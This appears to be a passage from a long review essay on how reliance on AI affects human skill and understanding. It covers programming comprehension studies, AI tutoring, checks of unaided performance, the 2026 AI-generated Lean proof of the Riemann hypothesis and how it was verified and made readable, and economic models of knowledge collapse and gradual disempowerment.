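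Oertel and colleagues used a test that depends less on the wording of questions. Their 35 participants, from students to professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third the participant had never seen.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
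| Adjusted time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's. AI saved them about 10 minutes of writing per task. Searching the AI-assisted code for errors took only 30 seconds longer, although they missed more of them. The code was short, and several participants expected the gap to grow in larger programs, which the experiment did not test. Memory again helped people find errors. They reported recognising 59% of the errors they found in code they had written alone because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code.

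Their ratings did not reliably reflect this difference, as 18 of the 33 participants rated their understanding of both pieces equally. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one said any remaining faults were a problem for later.

Working code is also an unreliable sign of understanding. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. One developer could not explain a program that passed 112 of 136 tests, while another passed only 31 but explained the solution well. The other eight developers' performance matched their understanding. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 developers that found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and on how people work.

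### When AI tutoring beats ordinary teaching

Some trials of AI in education found clear benefits, including the one in Sierra Leone. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes another, in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

These results are consistent with the Turkish experiment, because the successful tutor made students complete the reasoning steps themselves, while GPT Base would do the steps for them. The tutor also replaced a class, in which a teacher has to move at one pace for everyone, whereas GPT Base replaced some of the effort that students are meant to make when they practice.

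A similar difference may exist in medicine. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. A system that marks a growth during training can show a beginner what to look for. But the study included only six doctors, so the result could easily be due to other differences between them.

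### Measuring unaided performance

A team that relies on AI can regularly test its members without it. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. A combined figure could stay high while unaided skill declines.

For rare events, this takes more data than one person can supply. The number of examinations needed in each period is approximately

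*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates before and after. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 813

The doctors in the Polish study did an average of 42 unaided examinations each in the first three months. A hospital could check a whole department with that many examinations per doctor, but to check individual doctors it would need recorded cases with known answers.

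The tests also need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by changing recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings.

Competitive programming already has regular tests without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that cannot stop people from using AI. A style of practice that the paper links to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. The paper interprets this as a sign that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. Contests that identify skilled people do not necessarily help anyone keep the skill. None of these studies tested whether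 regular checks prevent a loss, although the memory experiments suggest that people retain more when they know a test is coming.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A team can also require people to write down a prediction, an explanation or a first attempt before the AI gives its answer. The best evidence for this is indirect. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, largely avoided the harm done by GPT Base, and the students did not choose which one they got. The results from Liu and colleagues and from Shen and Tamkin also support this approach, but people in those studies chose how to use the AI.

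*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to notice how they are thinking, reduces offloading to AI assistants. This is promising, but a team would still need to test people without AI to know whether they had learned more.

Whether people think a problem through before or after they see the AI's answer may matter less than how much effort they put into understanding it. The two programmers with the highest scores in Shen and Tamkin's study let the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood. A team could test this by asking half its members to predict the answer before they see it and the other half to explain it afterwards, then testing everyone alone a month later. Both methods take time, so a team will probably want to reserve them for skills it has decided to keep.

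### Choosing which skills to let go

Nobody needs to keep every skill. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer "skill reallocation" to "deskilling" because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining hidden areas and deciding what to do next. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot. They consider it unsafe when an institution does not preserve the abilities people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong. Autopilot also illustrates this risk, as Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

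Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study had their own rules for when to use AI. Eleven were more willing to delegate work that was simple, unimportant or easy to check, and seven avoided AI when they were learning something new or working on their own projects. These rules are sensible, but no experiment covered here compared teams that followed them with teams that did not.

Giving up one skill can weaken others that depend on it. A software team that stops writing code by hand, and plans to keep only the ability to find errors in what the AI writes, may lose that ability too. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned to find errors by making them, and five of Oertel's participants said their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. Before giving up a skill, a team should check whether people can still do the work that depends on it. It could have a few members stop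 practising the skill first, then plant errors in the AI's work and compare how many they catch with how many their colleagues do.

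## When a field gets answers before it understands them

A whole field can acquire answers faster than its members learn the reasons for them, as happened in mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) started from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

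*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems and described 63% of them as fully solved. Pagel calls these results mostly unintelligible to humans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers, but only once they understand them (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

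### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion of these zeros, and many theorems already began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

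On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page announcement that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. No paper accompanied the announcement. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the proof's length in ordinary mathematical language as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had written that it would exceed 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke.

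Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. But Go professionals could see the whole of move 37 and argue about it, whereas nobody has read the whole Riemann proof.

### What the computer check guarantees

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

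Buzzard therefore recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof. Volunteers answered them for the Riemann proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Is the statement right? It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled all of it without errors.
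3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat these checks, so believing the theorem does not require trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

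A paper that comes with Lean code may not have passed such tests. OpenAI supplied code for 290 of its theorems, but Buzzard writes that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

The kernel also checks a brilliant idea and a line of routine algebra in the same way, so passing the check does not explain the theorem. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "We don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026).

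A very long proof can still rest on an argument that people understand. In September Anthropic released a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It followed a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The code confirmed an argument that mathematicians already understood.

### Making the proof readable

Mathematicians began to work through the Riemann proof on the day of its release. Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

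1. Methods from number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers, and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with this limit, so there are none.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that would pair any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

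The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first is harder and combines several advanced areas of number theory. Mathematicians can therefore describe the proof's steps but cannot explain why the limit holds.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. Here too, the hard part is proving an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes. The second draft reduces this bound to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. AI can draft pages much faster than people can absorb them, so page counts are a poor measure of progress.

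Other volunteers tried to shorten the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code would have shortened it by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted two complete rewrites.

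| Version | Lines of code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | Proving the theorem |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | Reading, with explanations and a guide |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | Being as short as possible |

The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. At the original's ratio of pages to code, it would correspond to roughly 310 pages of ordinary mathematics. Jay estimated just under 1,300 pages, using the figure that Alpöge called a joke. Both estimates are rough, because compact code probably fits more mathematics into each line.

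AI did much of this work, but its explanations need checking. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, uses a classifier to predict which field of mathematics each file belongs to. The classifier and a language model agree on the field only about half the time.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the new ideas. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports the same from using AI models in research. Tao expects the writing to improve, but worries about what readers could lose when it does. In a paper by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. If AI removes these signs, the proof may be easy to read but hard to learn from. The survey *From Solvers to Research*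 (2026) reports that the mathematician Martin Hairer's practice includes rewriting material in his own words.

Eleven days after the announcement, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Tao proposes, as a minimum standard, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. But such a talk doesn't test whether the audience understands the result. A stricter test, as with individual learners, would be whether mathematicians could apply the same method to a new problem without AI, by adapting the bound on prime sums to prove something else.

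### Do people have to understand a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. Normally, someone with enough training can go through a proof and see for themselves that the theorem is true. On their view, the Lean code is evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it.

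The opposite view also has a long history. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. By that definition, Alpöge's code is a proof whether or not anyone understands it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares this with software, where people accept a chess-playing neural network as a program although nobody can explain what it has learned about chess. But Nesterov adds that mathematicians have never written their papers in Hilbert's form.

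Much of this dispute is about the word "proof". Both sides can accept that the theorem is true and that nobody can yet explain why. In practice, they disagree about whether the work is finished. Idrissi gives the most convincing answer, which is that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but the work isn't done until people know what makes it true. For example, the truth of the Riemann hypothesis was enough to settle the theorems that assumed it, but mathematicians can use the new methods elsewhere only if they understand them.

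*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) places more weight on understanding. It opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes a preprint whose main theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. Those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem and appeared in a 700-page book. Yet mathematicians give the credit and the best jobs to people who prove hard theorems. This worked reasonably well when proving a hard theorem usually required new understanding, but AI can now supply the theorem without giving people the understanding.

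Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people and machines understand programs, suspects that critics are changing their standard now that a machine has met it, as people often do. Thurston's 1994 essay weakens that charge because it predates today's AI systems.

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky suggests that a proof might be easier to understand if it is short relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A mathematician can write "group" instead of repeating the definition, and can name any argument that keeps recurring. Letovsky's thesis software did something similar for programs, replacing familiar patterns with short names to try to make the program easier to follow.

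The rewritten Riemann proofs support this idea only in part. Both are far shorter than the original, but the edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Letovsky acknowledges that size may not be the only criterion. A short name, such as one of the words Hewitt and colleagues coined for machine concepts, also helps only readers who already know what it means.

### Where the work piles up

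Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two most. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", a backlog of results at each later stage. Faster checking can also create problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

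In other sciences, the backlog forms earlier, when ideas are tested. No program can check whether a drug works, so researchers still have to test new drugs on people, however quickly AI proposes them.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think a tool is neutral when it reflects the views of its developers and the people whose data trained it.

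This argument is about risks and includes no experiment to show how common the illusions are. Mathematicians admit that they do not understand the Riemann proof, so the first illusion has not taken hold there. The second seems more likely. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and a field that follows such successes could neglect questions that the model handles badly or that nobody has stated precisely.

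### A model of knowledge collapse

A backlog means people understand a smaller share of what is known. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether AI could also make people know less than before. In their mathematical model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms.

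People learn about their own case by making an effort. The same effort adds a little to everyone's general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. But each contribution is too small to benefit the person who makes it, so people choose their effort only for the sake of their own case. In simplified notation, they increase it until the cost of a little more effort equals

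reward for a little more effort = constant × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*)

Here *X* is the stock of general knowledge, and *G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general part of a decision right. *Y* is the information a person has about their own case, from both their own effort and AI, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more of that information would help. Better AI advice raises *Y*, which lowers *g*(*Y*), so people make less effort. They still make better decisions at first, because the advice is good.

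The harm comes later, through the stock of general knowledge:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*

*E* is how much everyone's effort adds to knowledge, and *D* is how much the world changes in each period, making old knowledge less useful. Suppose *X* = 1, *E* = 1 and *D* = 0.5. Then 1/*X*(next) = 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, and knowledge stays at 1. If AI halves *E*, knowledge falls to 0.86 in the next period. If *E* then stayed at 0.5, knowledge would settle at about 0.78 rather than collapse.

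A collapse requires a feedback loop in which less general knowledge lowers *G*(*X*) and makes effort less rewarding, so people put in even less. When *X* is already small, halving it reduces the reward for effort by about 29% and the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge by about 75%. Knowledge therefore keeps shrinking towards zero only if people respond to a 29% smaller reward by cutting their effort by more than 75%. If they do, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge in the model collapses from any starting point. If they cut their effort by less, better AI lowers general knowledge but never eliminates it.

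The result also depends on two other assumptions. One is that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. If it had some value on its own, people would always make some effort to learn, and some general knowledge would remain. The other is that AI gives advice on particular cases but discovers nothing general. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that if AI generates some general knowledge itself, the stock of general knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero.

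The second assumption fits programming forums better than mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people post less on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, because they ask AI instead. The assumption fits mathematics badly because AI is now producing theorems of very general use. But in the model, general knowledge is knowledge that people can apply, so a theorem that nobody understands adds little to it. How well the model describes mathematics therefore depends on how much of the new work people absorb.

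*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects to the model because nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to rewards, and because similar alarms have a long history. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that everyone in the model is alike and that its generations do not overlap. In reality, older people can pass on what they know, and some people learn because they enjoy it. A few people who learn for enjoyment would prevent a complete collapse, though perhaps not a large decline.

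In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that pool people's beliefs. In their model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

The Stone Center at MIT, which published the knowledge-collapse paper, draws a drastic policy from it, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls that paper's remedy politically infeasible. Another remedy is better sharing of what people learn, which always leaves them better off in the model. In mathematics, this would mean more time and credit for explaining and reviewing results, as Tao and Idrissi recommend.

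### From understanding to influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider power as well as knowledge. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, this dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing control. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in others, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change laws.

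The main question is whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer need them. Voters and owners have legal rights that do not depend on being useful, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these rights may not hold without the pressure people can exert while institutions need them. Their argument is theoretical, and the events in mathematics fit it only partly. Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof in a day with tools that anyone can inspect. But the volunteers who tried to shorten the proof failed, and Anthropic's staff succeeded, so the field relied on the company that produced the proof to make it easier to read.

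### Relying on experts

One reply to these worries is that people have always depended on experts they cannot check. Patients trust doctors, and mathematicians use theorems from other specialities without working through the proofs. If the only aim is to know what is true, a computer-checked proof is better than an expert's word, because other people can rerun the check.

The comparison fails when people need an explanation. An expert who proves a theorem normally understands the proof, can answer questions about it and can teach it to students. Alpöge may not be able to do this for the whole Riemann proof. He has written that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

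Trust in experts also depends on a record that other people keep checking. Idrissi argues that AI systems need the same scrutiny, since a model may become less reliable after an update or on a new subject. Asking a second model is less useful than asking a second expert if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, so Idrissi does not count agreement between models as independent confirmation.

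Checking AI output requires people who know enough to spot its errors. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another economic model, treats this ability as a public good because everyone benefits when many people have it, but each person who lets AI do the thinking bears only a small part of the resulting loss. Mathematicians can lose some of this ability and still reject false proofs, because the Lean kernel checks proofs without relying on their skill. Hospitals have no equivalent check, so if doctors can no longer judge a diagnosis themselves, they may discover a model's mistakes only from what happens to patients.
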